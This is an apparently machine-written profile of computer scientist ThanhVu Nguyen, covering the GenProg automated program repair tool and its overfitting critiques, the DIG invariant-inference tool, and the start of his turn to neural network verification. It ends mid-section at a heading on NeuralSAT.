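# ThanhVu Nguyen: from automated program repair to neural network verification

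## Career, turn to neural networks and basic concepts

ThanhVu (Vu) Nguyen is a computer scientist at George Mason University in Virginia. He worked for about fourteen years on finding and repairing errors in ordinary software. Around 2022, he turned to proving properties of neural networks. He brought the methods of the older field with him, so his work is a fair test of how far ideas about program correctness apply to systems that nobody wrote line by line.

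### From Penn State to George Mason

Nguyen earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Penn State in 2003 and a master's in 2006, with a thesis on graph colouring. From 2004 to 2006 he was also an intern at the Naval Research Laboratory. *ThanhVu (Vu) Huy Nguyen’s Curriculum Vitae* lists a dozen papers he wrote there with James Smith III. Many of them are about controlling teams of drones. Several use genetic programming, a technique that mutates and recombines candidate programs and keeps the ones that score best. He soon used the same technique in GenProg, which repairs faulty programs automatically.

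After an internship at Lockheed Martin in 2007, Nguyen began a doctorate at the University of New Mexico, during which he returned to the Naval Research Laboratory in 2012–2013. His advisers were Stephanie Forrest and Deepak Kapur. He published the first GenProg papers in 2009 with Forrest, Westley Weimer and Claire Le Goues. Kapur was a co-author on DIG, a tool that infers properties of a program from its runs, first published in 2012. Nguyen's dissertation, *Automating Program Verification and Repair Using Invariant Analysis and Test Input Generation*, dates from August 2014. (The university's repository gives 2010, but he received the degree in 2014.) It includes DIG and a proof that certain formulations of two problems, verifying a program and having a computer write one, are equivalent, so researchers can apply tools for either problem to the other.

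He then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher with Jeff Foster at the University of Maryland, College Park, where he began studying software with so many configuration options that nobody can try every combination. He became an assistant professor at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln in 2016 and moved to George Mason University at the same rank in August 2021. He became an associate professor between 8 September 2023, when his CV still gave the old title, and 23 October 2024, when the university's Faculty Senate listed him under the new one. He directs the university's master's programme in software engineering and leads the Roars (Research on Automated Reasoning Systems) Lab.

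### The turn to neural networks

The best record of Nguyen's move to neural networks is his application for a National Science Foundation CAREER award, which supports researchers early in a faculty post. After winning the award, he published the application with comments in the margin to guide later applicants. In *ThanhVu Nguyen’s Annotated NSF CAREER’23 Proposal*, he describes neural network verification as a completely new direction for him and the application as his third and last try. He had only one short related paper, announced by the Roars Lab in December 2021, on graph neural networks, which take graphs as inputs. But he could offer reviewers a working prototype of NeuralSAT, the neural network verifier that became his third main project, and some preliminary results from it.

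He made the choice despite thinking it was risky, partly because he felt strongly about the topic and partly, it seems, because he was tired of his old one. He advises that working on a very new direction is feasible, "especially if you no longer want to work on something" that has taken up almost ten years. Finding the right reviewers took some effort, because the first programme manager he wrote to suggested a second, who referred him to a third.

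In September 2023, Nguyen wrote in his *Research and Teaching Statement* that he seems to develop a major new interest every seven years. The dates he gives fit this pattern: program repair and invariants from 2008, configurable software from 2015, and neural networks from 2022. He thinks changing fields may make him less well known in any one of them, but it lets him carry methods from one to the next. He expected to work on neural networks for another five or six years.

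Nguyen has continued his earlier research, despite his remark about ten years. In the same statement, he lists program repair and configurable systems as current work and calls invariant generation his "bread and butter", which he can always rely on for research and funding. His CAREER application also draws on his invariant work. One of its plans for making NeuralSAT more precise reuses a geometric technique from that work, and for a pilot study he and his collaborators ran an existing invariant tool on a small graph neural network.

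Nguyen began writing the application in May 2022, after almost a year on the topic, submitted it in late July and learned in mid-December that it had succeeded. The award is worth $510,509 and runs from August 2023 to July 2028, with Nguyen as sole principal investigator. It funds NeuralSAT and related work: proofs that can back up a verifier's answers, stress tests to find bugs in verifiers, and an extension to graph neural networks. George Mason University's *Boom crash* (2023) announced it as a grant "that could steer AI safely". Amazon gave an unrestricted $50,000 for the same line of work in 2023, and George Mason University records a grant from NVIDIA in 2025 and a second Amazon award, under the heading of reliable AI, in 2026.

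Hai Duong, who had studied electrical engineering in Hanoi, joined the lab as a doctoral student in August 2022, just after the application went in. Nguyen names him as NeuralSAT's main developer. Matthew Dwyer of the University of Virginia had published with Nguyen on invariants since 2017, and from 2018 to 2021 they shared an Army Research Office grant of about $550,000, which Dwyer led. Dwyer then became a co-author on NeuralSAT, and all three are co-authors of the papers that Duong lists for 2025.

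### What Nguyen means by AI safety

Nguyen lists this work under "Safe AI". He argues that neural networks have bugs, just as software does. Some produce unexpected results on inputs unlike their training data, and others misclassify inputs that an attacker has slightly altered. Since people now use networks in cars, power grids and aircraft collision avoidance, he says engineers should test, validate and eventually verify them against the relevant standards of robustness and safety.

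In autumn 2023 Nguyen started a graduate course at George Mason on "AI safety and assurance", and 35 students registered. He planned to use NeuralSAT as the course's verification tool and to assign students to write a program that searches for inputs that fool a network. He also meant to turn the lectures into a free interactive book, with code that readers can edit and run in the browser.

His recent work continues in this direction. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, which Nguyen co-authored, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) studied a network that reconstructs images from a noisy radio signal. They argue that testing such a network on samples can reveal faults but cannot guarantee that there are none. They therefore computed an upper limit on the average pixel error for every signal within a stated range of noise, and then sent ten images over a real radio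 link, thirty times each. The largest error they measured was 0.082, against a proven limit of 0.128. Ten images are a small sample and, as they make clear, the guarantee covers only signals within the stated range of noise.

This is safety in the engineering sense, like the safety of a bridge or a braking system. Nguyen does not discuss alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers intend), catastrophic risk or AI policy in his 2023 statement.

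The comparison with software bugs works up to a point. A bug is a departure from what a program should do, so someone must first specify what it should do. Nguyen notes that software developers often see this as a "specification burden" and write nothing down. For many networks, even a willing developer couldn't write a full specification, because nobody knows how to write a formula for "this picture contains a pedestrian". Researchers therefore verify the properties they can write, for instance that a small change to a picture leaves the network's answer the same. A network might pass every such check and still miss a pedestrian in a scene unlike any it was trained on. Verification can be very useful for a collision-avoidance controller, because engineers can define the dangerous situations numerically, but it is less useful for a system whose task is hard to specify.

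### Basic concepts

All three of Nguyen's projects rely on a few ideas about programs, which one short program can explain. The program is meant to compute the square of a whole number n. It adds the first n odd numbers, whose sum is n². For n = 3, it adds 1, 3 and 5 and returns 9.

```
square(n):
    i = 0
    s = 0
    while i < n:
        s = s + 2*i + 1
        i = i + 1
    return s
```

*Program analysis* is automatic reasoning about what a program does. Static analysis works from the code. A tool can tell without running anything that the loop never starts when n is zero or negative, and that the program then returns 0. Dynamic analysis works from observed runs. Suppose a tool runs the program with n = 5 and notes the values of i and s each time the run reaches the `while` line. It gets this record:

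| i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |

A *test suite* is a set of inputs with expected outputs, such as 0 for the input 0, 1 for 1, and 25 for 5. The program passes all three tests, which shows that it is correct for those inputs but not whether it is correct for any others.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what the program must do. Suppose the specification is that the program returns n² for every whole number n. The program violates it despite passing its tests, because for n = −3 the loop never starts and the program returns 0 instead of 9. The input −3 is a *counterexample*, a concrete input that violates the specification, and one is enough to show that the program does not meet it. A programmer can now repair the code, say by replacing n with its absolute value in the first line, or can decide that the program was never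 meant to handle negative numbers and narrow the specification to "if n is at least 0, the program returns n²". Nguyen writes properties of neural networks in the same if–then form, with a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then meet.

An *invariant* is a property that holds every time a program reaches a given point. The record above suggests that s = i² is an invariant at the `while` line. It also suggests false ones, such as "i is at most 5", which holds in that run but fails when n = 6. The true property is that i never exceeds n, provided that n is at least 0. Any invariant a tool infers from runs is therefore a guess until somebody proves it.

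*Verification* means proving that a specification holds for every allowed input, tested or not. For the narrowed specification the two invariants, s = i² and i ≤ n, do most of the work:

1. They hold at the start, when i and s are both 0 and n is at least 0.
2. Each pass through the loop preserves them. If s = i² before the pass, then s becomes i² + 2i + 1 afterwards, which is (i + 1)², and i has just become i + 1. The loop only runs when i is less than n, so after adding 1 to i it is still at most n.
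3. The loop must stop, because i grows by 1 on each pass. When it stops, i is no longer less than n, and since it is also at most n, it equals n. So s = n², and the program returns the right answer.

These few lines cover infinitely many inputs. The hard part is finding the invariants in the first place, and DIG exists for that purpose.

People rarely check such steps by hand. They use an *SMT solver* (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories), a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true together. To check the second step, a verifier uses the solver to look for a violation, meaning whole numbers i, s and n such that s = i² and i < n, but s + 2i + 1 differs from (i + 1)². No such numbers exist, so the solver reports that the constraints are unsatisfiable, which proves that each pass preserves s = i². If the verifier instead looks for a negative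 n whose square differs from 0, the solver finds one, perhaps −1, which is a counterexample to the original, broader specification. On harder arithmetic, a solver may run out of time and give no answer. Nguyen wrote the first version of a helper library for using Z3, Microsoft's SMT solver, from Python. He tells his students that Amazon's cloud business calls Z3 billions of times a day.

All this assumes that one can trust the verifier. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. One that tried every n from 0 to 1,000, found no error and reported that the program squares all whole numbers would be unsound, because that claim is false for −1. A sound verifier may still fail to prove a true property. If it tracked only the signs of i and s, it could prove that the result is never negative but not that it is n², and it would have to answer "unknown". A false proof is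 worse than an "unknown" because people stop looking for the error. In the CAREER application, Nguyen reports from his own experience that even mature, well-known verifiers for neural networks can report false properties as proved, and he gives this as the reason for spending part of the grant on checking the verifiers.

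## GenProg: repairing programs by evolutionary search

GenProg repairs C programs. It tests its repairs without proving them correct, so it can handle a wide range of software but can accept a wrong repair. Before developing it with Nguyen, Forrest and Le Goues, Weimer had devised a method that repaired programs from a formal specification. Very little existing software comes with a formal specification, but most projects have some tests.

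### How the search works

Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009), describe a search modelled on biological evolution. The user supplies the program's source code, a few tests that it passes and at least one that it fails. GenProg then works in five steps:

1. It runs the tests and records which statements each run visits. A statement that only the failing run visits gets a weight of 1. One that a passing run visits too gets 0.01. All others get 0, and GenProg never changes them.
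2. It makes 40 copies of the program and mutates them. The chance of changing a statement is its weight times a fixed mutation rate of 6%. GenProg deletes the statement, inserts another one after it or puts another in its place, with equal probability. The other statement always comes from somewhere in the same program.
3. It compiles each variant, runs the tests and computes a score, called the fitness: one point for each originally passing test that the variant passes, and ten for each originally failing one. A variant that doesn't compile scores 0. In the experiments this happened to about a third of them.
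4. It drops the variants that score 0 and picks parents at random from the rest, favouring high scores. In a step called crossover, it cuts two parents at the same point and exchanges the statements after the cut. In the 2009 version one parent was always the original program, so crossover could undo harmful changes. GenProg then mutates parents and children and scores them again, for up to ten generations. If that fails, it starts afresh with a weight of 0 instead of 0.01 and half the mutation rate.
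5. It stops at the first variant that passes every test. That variant usually contains useless changes, so GenProg tries leaving them out and keeps only those without which some test fails. In one case this cut a patch from 52 lines to 11.

GenProg builds repairs only from statements already in the program, because its authors reasoned that a programmer who forgot a check in one place has probably written a similar one elsewhere. The weights narrow the search much further. *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair* (Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of atris, a Tetris game of 21,553 lines. It has 6,470 statements that GenProg could change, but only 34 of them lie on the failing run and on no passing run.

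### A worked example

Weimer and colleagues illustrate the method with Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers a and b. In outline, their faulty version is:

```
1  if a == 0:
2      print b
3  while b != 0:
4      if a > b:
5          a = a - b
       else:
6          b = b - a
7  print a
8  exit
```

For a = 0 and b = 55, the program prints the right answer, 55, at line 2. Then it enters the loop, where line 6 subtracts 0 from b forever. The failing test uses the input (0, 55) and requires the program to print 55 and stop. A passing test uses (1071, 1029), for which the program correctly prints 21.

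The failing run visits lines 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The passing run visits every line except 2. So line 2 gets a weight of 1, lines 1, 3, 4 and 6 get 0.01, and lines 5, 7 and 8 get 0, although GenProg can still copy code from them.

With these two tests, the original program scores 1. A variant that only prints b and exits would score 10, because it handles (0, 55) correctly but prints 1029 for the other test. Now suppose that GenProg copies `exit` from line 8 and `a = a - b` from line 5, and inserts them in that order after line 2. This variant prints 55 and stops. It still prints 21 for the other test, which never reaches line 2, so it scores 11 and the search ends. Removing `a = a - b` makes no difference, since the program has already stopped, but removing `exit` brings back the endless loop. The final patch is therefore a single `exit` after line 2, which is what a human would probably have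 written.

GenProg found a repair for this program in 54 of 100 trials, taking 149 seconds on average when it succeeded. It found no repairs when run without the weights.

When a program fails more than one test, a variant can also score higher by fixing only some of the failures. On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's Zune music players froze because their calendar code looped forever on the last day of a leap year. Forrest and colleagues gave GenProg that code with two failing and five passing tests. In the run they describe, an early variant passed one of the failing tests but failed four of the five that the original code passed. By the weights above, its score still rose from 5 to 11. GenProg kept it, and in the sixth generation further mutations turned it into a full repair with a score of 25.

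### What the experiments found

The four authors published their main results at two 2009 conferences, ICSE (software engineering) and GECCO (evolutionary computation), and in a longer journal article, *GenProg* (2012), by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues. They ran 100 trials on each program, usually with one failing test and two to six passing ones.

| | ICSE 2009 | GECCO 2009 | Journal 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
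| Programs | 10 | the same 10 and the Zune code | 16 |
| Lines of code | 63,249 | about 63,000 | 1.25 million, of which GenProg worked on 120,000 |
| Types of defect | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Average success rate | 58.7% | about 60% | 77% |
| Average run time | 185 seconds | 190 seconds | 357 seconds |

The first four types of defect were endless loops, crashes from invalid memory access, and two kinds of buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The 2012 article added more security flaws, such as integer overflows, and much larger programs, though for some of these GenProg searched only one module, such as a single file of the directory server openldap. George Mason University's *GenProg’s decade-defining developments in debugging* (2025) describes repairs to programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, but this figure includes code that GenProg did not search.

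The averages combine very different results, since GenProg repaired most programs either nearly always or rarely. A program's size affected success less than its number of suspicious statements did. GenProg succeeded in 82% of trials on atris but in only 5% on flex, a slightly shorter program. The weights add up to 34 for atris and to more than 3,800 for flex.

Evolutionary search seems to have contributed less than one might expect. Forrest and colleagues found that a conventional form of crossover did about as well as theirs, and that GenProg needed fewer than four generations on average. They concluded that much of the cleverness was in how they represented programs, scored variants and trimmed the result.

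In these papers, a patch counts as a success if it passes the supplied tests. For the 2012 article, the authors also checked the patches for three web programs on new inputs. They sent each program 100,000 randomly generated requests and found no new failures, and the patches stopped ten variations of each original attack. The authors reported that the patch for PHP, a language for web programming, passed these checks even though it had disabled the replacement of single characters in text.

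### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The first paper already contained several such cases. GenProg repaired an endless loop in indent, which formats source code, by removing the program's handling of one style of comment. It repaired the game atris by making it ignore each user's saved preferences. When Weimer and colleagues left out the one test in which a user sends data to the web server nullhttpd, GenProg closed a security hole by disabling users' ability to send data. With the test included, it found a patch that kept this feature. They presented this as a trade-off between quick repairs and the effort of supplying more tests.

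Researchers now call the problem *overfitting*, which means that a patch passes the tests used to build it but doesn't meet the specification those tests represent. GenProg is especially prone to it because deleting code is an easy way to stop a fault, and a small test suite won't show what other functionality the deletion removed.

The most damaging criticism of GenProg came from Qi, Long and colleagues at MIT. Their 2015 paper, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined a larger GenProg study from 2012 by Le Goues, Michael Dewey-Vogt, Forrest and Weimer. Nguyen was not involved in the 2012 study. According to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014), that study covered 105 defects in programs totalling 5.1 million lines, and GenProg repaired 55 of the defects for about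 $7 each.

Qi and colleagues reran the study's 414 patches and found that only 110 gave correct output on the tests GenProg had used to accept them. GenProg had accepted the others because the test scripts were faulty. Most of the scripts for libtiff, an image library, checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, not that it produced the right image. PHP's test script itself ran on the modified version of PHP, so a version that crashed could pass.

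The MIT researchers judged that GenProg had produced a correct patch for only 2 of the 105 defects. Of the 110 patches that passed the tests, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. One group of patches removed a safety check from libtiff, reopening an old security hole. The researchers built Kali, a tool that can only remove or bypass code. It found correct patches for 3 defects and test-passing patches for 27, compared with 2 and 18 for GenProg. When they reran GenProg with corrected scripts and stronger tests, it found no patches.

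They suggest two reasons. First, most of these defects had only one failing test, so the search had little partial progress to reward and came close to random guessing. Second, GenProg's edits were too limited. A newer tool, SPR, could in principle express correct patches for 20 of the defects, but GenProg could express only 3 of those patches. Two of the critics, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, had built SPR, so they had a stake in the comparison. But for each wrong patch, the critics published a test that exposes it, so anyone can check their count.

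Qi and colleagues also examined the eleven defects in Nguyen's two 2009 papers and judged nine of the patches incorrect. The two they accepted were for programs of under 30 lines, which must be the divisor example and the Zune code. In the 2012 article, however, the GenProg team had reported, after inspecting the code by hand, that three of those nine patches removed only faulty code. Even so, the early experiments are much better evidence that GenProg could make failing tests pass than that it could fix real bugs.

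Smith, Barr, Le Goues and colleagues measured overfitting more directly in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They collected 998 faulty programs by first-year students for six assignments, each with two independent test suites. GenProg built its patches with one suite, and the researchers tested them with the other. The median patch passed 75% of the second suite. Better coverage in the first suite led to better patches. But when a program already passed most of its tests, GenProg was about as likely to break something as to fix it. The students also overfitted, and GenProg did no worse. The programs were tiny and written by beginners, so the exact figures may not apply to professional software.

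### The authors' reply

GenProg's authors had never presented tests as a full guarantee. In the 2012 article they wrote that GenProg could not account for behaviour the tests did not exercise, and that they had not designed it to replace human developers. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues replied more fully in a retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025). They wrote that GenProg was important as an "existence proof" that a computer could generate useful patches for real programs, and that many details of the algorithm mattered less.

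They accept that tests are only a partial specification, but argue that researchers now judge patch quality too strictly when they compare each patch with the developer's own. For example, GenProg stopped an attack on openldap by deleting a faulty loop. The deletion limited the server to 127 kinds of request tag, but openldap defines only about 30, so the patched server behaves just as it would with the official fix. They add that the right standard depends on how the patch will be used. A developer may get ideas from an imperfect suggestion, and an operator facing a severe attack at night may prefer a server with one feature missing.

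This is a fair answer to the general complaint, and the openldap case shows that a patch can differ from the developer's and still be good. But that answer doesn't justify a patch that reopens a security hole. The retrospective cites the study of student programs but doesn't address the MIT count.

### Repair with language models

GenProg could only delete statements or copy existing ones. As of 2026, language models have replaced random mutation as the obvious source of candidate repairs. An agent built on one can read a bug report and the surrounding code, write statements that appear nowhere in the program, and often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

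But repair tools still propose a change and then run the tests. The 2025 retrospective notes that researchers still rely on tests to judge repairs, including those by language models, so the danger of overfitting remains. It also reports that developers seem more willing than before to accept a slightly wrong suggestion and correct it. It cites a 2024 study in which correct suggestions raised people's chances of fixing a bug much more than overfitted ones lowered them.

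### Nguyen's part and the awards

Nguyen is the second author on both 2009 papers and on the 2012 article. None of the three describes each author's contribution, so his exact share is hard to establish. Le Goues made GenProg the main contribution of her dissertation, and she, Forrest and Weimer led much of the later work. Nguyen deserves credit as one of the method's four creators, but not for the 105-defect study.

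GenProg has won three retrospective awards. George Mason University lists two from 2019: ICSE's Most Influential Paper award, for the 2009 ICSE paper, and an impact award for the GECCO paper from SIGEVO, the Association for Computing Machinery's group on evolutionary computation. In 2025 *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, which published the 2012 article, gave GenProg its 50th Anniversary Most Influential Paper Award. All three awards honour influence, which GenProg clearly had. Automated repair grew into a research field of its own, and Facebook put two repair tools into use. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming lists the slides for the 2019 ICSE award, and their title, "It does what you say, not what you mean", is an admission of the critics' main point.

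## DIG: inferring program invariants from runs

GenProg relied on tests because most programs come without a written specification. DIG, short for dynamic invariant generator, infers part of a specification from records of a program's runs by finding relations between the variables that held in all of them. Programmers can read these relations as documentation, and a verifier can use those that hold for every possible run in a proof.

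Daikon, the best-known earlier tool of this kind, starts from a fixed list of templates, such as x ≤ y, and discards any that a run violates. This is quick, but no list can cover every relation. *Using Dynamic Analysis to Discover Polynomial and Array Invariants* (Nguyen, Kapur and colleagues, 2012) explains that Daikon's linear templates involve at most three variables. Daikon therefore misses the central fact about a division program, x = qy + r, where x is the dividend, y the divisor, q the quotient and r the remainder. DIG calculates this relation from the records, without a list of templates.

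### Finding equations

For example, in the program from the first section, which squares n by adding odd numbers, DIG records the values of i and s each time a run reaches the `while` line. It lists all terms up to a chosen degree, which for degree 2 are 1, i, s, i², i·s and s². It then gives each term an unknown coefficient and looks for coefficients that make the sum zero for every record.

With only the terms 1, i, s and i², the equation is c₁ + c₂i + c₃s + c₄i² = 0. The first three records turn it into:

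- i = 0, s = 0: c₁ = 0
- i = 1, s = 1: c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ = 0
- i = 2, s = 4: c₁ + 2c₂ + 4c₃ + 4c₄ = 0

Since c₁ is 0, subtracting twice the second line from the third leaves 2c₃ + 2c₄ = 0, so c₄ = −c₃ and c₂ = 0. Up to scale, the only solution is s = i². The next record, i = 3 and s = 9, also fits this equation, although it was not used in the calculation.

The relation between s and i is a curve, but the equations for its coefficients are linear, so any standard equation solver can handle them. Users can also add their own terms, such as the logarithms and sines in Nguyen's lecture slides, *Improving Software Quality using Automatic Invariant Discovery and Program Repair*.

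The number of terms limits the method. With n variables and degree d, there are (n + d)! / (n! d!) terms. Two variables give 6 terms at degree 2, while eight variables give 45 at degree 2 and 165 at degree 3. The solver's work grows with the cube of the number of terms. In *DIG*, the journal article that gave the tool its name, Nguyen, Kapur and colleagues (2014) report that one program with eight variables took 2.2 seconds at degree 2 and 53.9 seconds when DIG also tried degree 3. By default, DIG picks the highest degree that keeps the number of terms within 200.

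More terms also require more records. With all six terms and only the records for i = 0 to 3, the solver would also accept s² − 6is + 11s − 6i = 0, which holds for those four records but not for i = 4. DIG therefore uses 1.5 times as many records as terms to solve for the equations, and tests each result on 1,000 other records.

### Inequalities and "either-or" invariants

For inequalities, DIG treats each record as a point in space. With two variables, it draws the smallest convex polygon around the points, and each edge gives one inequality. With more terms, the polygon becomes a polyhedron with one dimension per term, and the computation needed to build it grows exponentially. Six variables at degree 2 need a polyhedron with 28 dimensions, which is not feasible to build.

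DIG can reduce the computation by considering three variables at a time, or by using octagons, which bound only single terms and the sums and differences of pairs. It can also combine the equations it finds with a loop's condition. In the division program, an inner loop runs only while r ≥ 2b. DIG finds the equation b = ya from the records and deduces r ≥ 2ya without building a polyhedron.

Any finite set of points has a boundary, even if the variable itself has no limit, so a tool can infer false invariants such as "i is at most 5". DIG builds polyhedra only on request. But the shape is always the smallest of its kind that contains the points, which can expose bugs. If a programmer expects an array index to stay at or below 99 and DIG reports a limit of 100, the index must have reached 100 in some run.

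Convex shapes can't express a choice between two cases. Nguyen, Kapur and colleagues (2014), in *Using Dynamic Analysis to Generate Disjunctive Invariants*, give this example:

```
y = 5
if x > y: x = y
while x <= 10:
    if x >= 5: y = y + 1
    x = x + 1
```

At the `while` line, y stays at 5 until x reaches 5, and then both rise together to 11. On a graph, the points form a bent line, and a convex polygon around them would also include points off the line. The true invariant is y = max(x, 5), so y is 5 when x is below 5 and equals x otherwise.

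They find it with *max-plus algebra*, in which taking the larger of two numbers replaces addition, and addition replaces multiplication. A line segment in this algebra can have a bend in ordinary geometry, so the smallest max-plus shape around the points follows the bend. (ReLU has the same kind of bend, which is why Nguyen later planned to use these shapes for neural networks.) General max-plus shapes take as much computation as polyhedra, so the team defined a "weak" form with only one unknown number per inequality, which DIG can calculate in a single pass over the records.

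### Arrays and the evaluations

DIG also finds relations between arrays, including nested lookups. Suppose A = [7, 1, −3], B = [1, −3, 5, 1, 0, 7, 1] and C = [8, 5, 6, 6, 2, 1, 4], counting positions from 0. The first element of A, 7, is at position 5 of B, and the number 5 is at position 1 of C. In the same way, the second element of A leads to position 2 or 3 of C, and the third leads to position 5. An SMT solver finds a linear formula that fits these positions, 2i + 1, so A[i] = B[C[2i + 1]]. In the 2012 experiments, using the solver cut the time for one encryption function from about five minutes to under five seconds.

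The team tested the method on short programs for arithmetic tasks such as division and square roots, and on an implementation of AES, a widely used encryption standard.

| | 2012 paper | 2014 *DIG* article |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic programs | 24 | 27 |
| Documented nonlinear invariants found | 35 of 35 | 41 of 41 |
| Documented AES invariants found | 17 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| False invariants reported | 6 | none |

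DIG also found true relations that nobody had documented. The 2012 paper won a distinguished paper award at that year's ICSE conference.

The perfect scores on arithmetic are less impressive than they look, because the programs are only about 20 lines long and Kapur, a co-author, had helped collect them for earlier research on the same type of invariant. The team also recorded values at the places where they knew an invariant existed. They reply that the computation needed depends on the number of variables and records, not on the length of the program. In the 2014 tests, Daikon found a few facts that DIG could not express, such as that one variable was always a power of two.

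AES is the more realistic test. It has 868 lines in 25 functions, and other researchers had written its 30 invariants by hand to verify it. The 13 that DIG missed have forms it doesn't support, and they include the invariants for the main encryption and decryption functions. Nguyen and colleagues consider saving about half of the manual work a strong result, which seems fair.

### Guess, check and refine

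DIG can overfit to the runs it analyzes, just as GenProg can overfit to its tests. To address this, Nguyen still guessed invariants from runs, which takes little computation, but then checked them against the program's code.

The 2014 paper on either-or invariants introduced a prover called KIP for this purpose. KIP uses *k-induction*, which assumes that a property has held for several steps in a row, rather than just one, and proves that it holds at the next. For example, a program might rotate the values 0, 1 and 2 through the variables x, y and z. Knowing only that x and y differ now doesn't prove that they will differ after the next rotation, because z might equal y. But if they have differed for three steps in a row, they must differ at the next, because every value is then back where it started. KIP also uses each invariant it has proved to help prove the others.

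Nguyen and colleagues tried this on 14 programs that need either-or invariants and on the 27 arithmetic programs. For the 14, DIG produced 16,055 candidates. KIP kept 264 that it could prove and that didn't follow from the rest, and these were enough to prove all 14 programs correct. The method also proved 22 of the 27 arithmetic programs correct, for a total of 36 of 41. In two of the five failures the SMT solver hung, in two DIG couldn't express the invariant, and in one the invariants were true but k-induction couldn't prove them. Some of the specifications were incomplete, though. Those for the sorting programs required the output to be in order, but not to contain the same numbers as the input.

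KIP separated good guesses from bad ones but didn't use the bad ones to make better guesses. By 2014 another group had taken DIG's equation method and added a feedback loop, in which a solver checks each equation and any counterexample becomes a new record.

Nguyen built his own version, NumInv, with researchers at Yale and Maryland, and presented it in 2017, after his move to Nebraska. In *A Counterexample-guided Approach to Finding Numerical Invariants*, Nguyen, Antopoulos and colleagues combine DIG's methods with KLEE, a tool for *symbolic execution*. KLEE runs a program on symbols instead of particular numbers, collects the conditions for taking each path, and solves them to find inputs that follow that path. To check a candidate invariant, NumInv adds a line to the program that a run can reach only if the candidate is false, and KLEE searches for an input that reaches it. On the division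 program, the first round of equation solving gave seven candidates. KLEE refuted five, and after two more rounds only the two true ones, b = ya and x = qy + r, remained.

NumInv is deliberately unsound, since it accepts a candidate invariant if KLEE finds no counterexample before its time runs out. The team argue that this works well in practice because existing provers struggle with nonlinear arithmetic, while KLEE usually finds a counterexample quickly if there is one. NumInv found strong enough invariants for 23 of the 27 arithmetic programs. The team also compared it with a rival, PIE, on 46 other programs. Although only PIE was given the property to prove, NumInv's invariants were at least as strong or more descriptive in 36 cases.

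NumInv can also work out running times. The team added a counter t for loop iterations to 19 small programs and obtained a useful formula for 18, three of them after small adjustments. One program has three nested loops, with limits n, m and N, and at first sight takes about n × m × N steps. NumInv returned an equation of degree 4 with 15 terms, which looks meaningless until one solves it for t. If m is at least 1, the solutions give the exact count in every case:

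- t = 0 if n = 0
- t = N + m + 1 if n is between 1 and N
- t = n + m(n − N) if n is greater than N

The best published limit had been n + mn + N.

*SymInfer* (Nguyen, Dwyer and Visser 2019, first presented in 2017) uses symbolic execution to guess invariants as well as to check them. It works with *symbolic states*, each of which describes many concrete states. In the squaring program, for example, "i = 2, s = 4 and n is at least 2" describes the third visit to the `while` line for every such n. A tool can draw records from symbolic states without running the program on chosen inputs. It can also use them to refute false guesses. For example, the state with i = 6 rules out "i is at most 5". But a loop with no fixed limit has infinitely many symbolic states, so a guess that holds in all the states examined may still be false.

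ThanhVu Nguyen and Dwyer wrote a longer version with KimHao Nguyen, then an undergraduate at Nebraska. It appeared online in 2021 as *Using Symbolic States to Infer Numerical Invariants* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2022). By then the approach was part of DIG, which accepts C and Java programs. On the *Archive* page of his website, ThanhVu Nguyen reports that DIG efficiently found more informative invariants than earlier tools on four sets of test programs.

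### Repair as a search for inputs

Nguyen's dissertation connects this work with program repair. *Reachability* is the question of whether any input makes a program reach a given location, which NumInv tries to answer using KLEE. *Template-based repair* is the question of whether the blanks in a program can be filled with values that make it pass all its tests. Nguyen proved that each problem can be turned into the other.

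Suppose a programmer mistypes the main line of the squaring program as `s = s + 2*i + 2`. We can turn the repair into a reachability problem by replacing the last 2 with an unknown c and writing a new program that takes c as its input, runs the loop on every test, and reaches a marked line only if all the outputs are right. If the tests require 1 for n = 1 and 25 for n = 5, only c = 1 reaches the line, so the repair is to change the last 2 to 1. If no input reaches the line, no repair of this form exists.

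In the other direction, we start with any program and a location in it. We replace the inputs with blanks and add a test that passes only if the run reaches the location. Any values for the blanks that make the test pass are inputs that reach the location.

CETI, the repair tool Nguyen built on this result, passes the transformed program to an existing verification tool. Unlike GenProg, CETI can introduce a number that appears nowhere in the original code. In his dissertation, Nguyen reports that CETI can have higher success rates than many standard repair methods. He published the theorem in 2017 with Kapur, Weimer and Forrest. If tests are the specification, though, CETI's repairs can overfit, as GenProg's can. At Nebraska, Nguyen also worked on repairing specifications. He, his doctoral student Guolong Zheng and others built tools that find and fix errors in models written in the specification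 language Alloy.

### What DIG led to

Much of Nguyen's later work at Nebraska extends DIG to new questions. DynamiTe (2020) uses nonlinear invariants to prove that a program terminates or that it can run forever. Dynaplex (2021) estimates the running time of recursive programs, and SLING (2019) infers properties of data structures in memory. For software with many configuration options, iGen (2016), which he began as a postdoc, and GenTree (2021) infer which combinations of settings cause a given behaviour, then check by running the software on new combinations. Nguyen also reports that a company that makes program analysis tools has built DIG into one of its projects. The Roars Lab maintains a collection of arithmetic programs with nonlinear invariants that is now part of SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers.

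## NeuralSAT: proving properties of neural networks

Unlike DIG, NeuralSAT is given a property and tries either to prove that a neural network satisfies it or to find a counterexample.

### The verification problem

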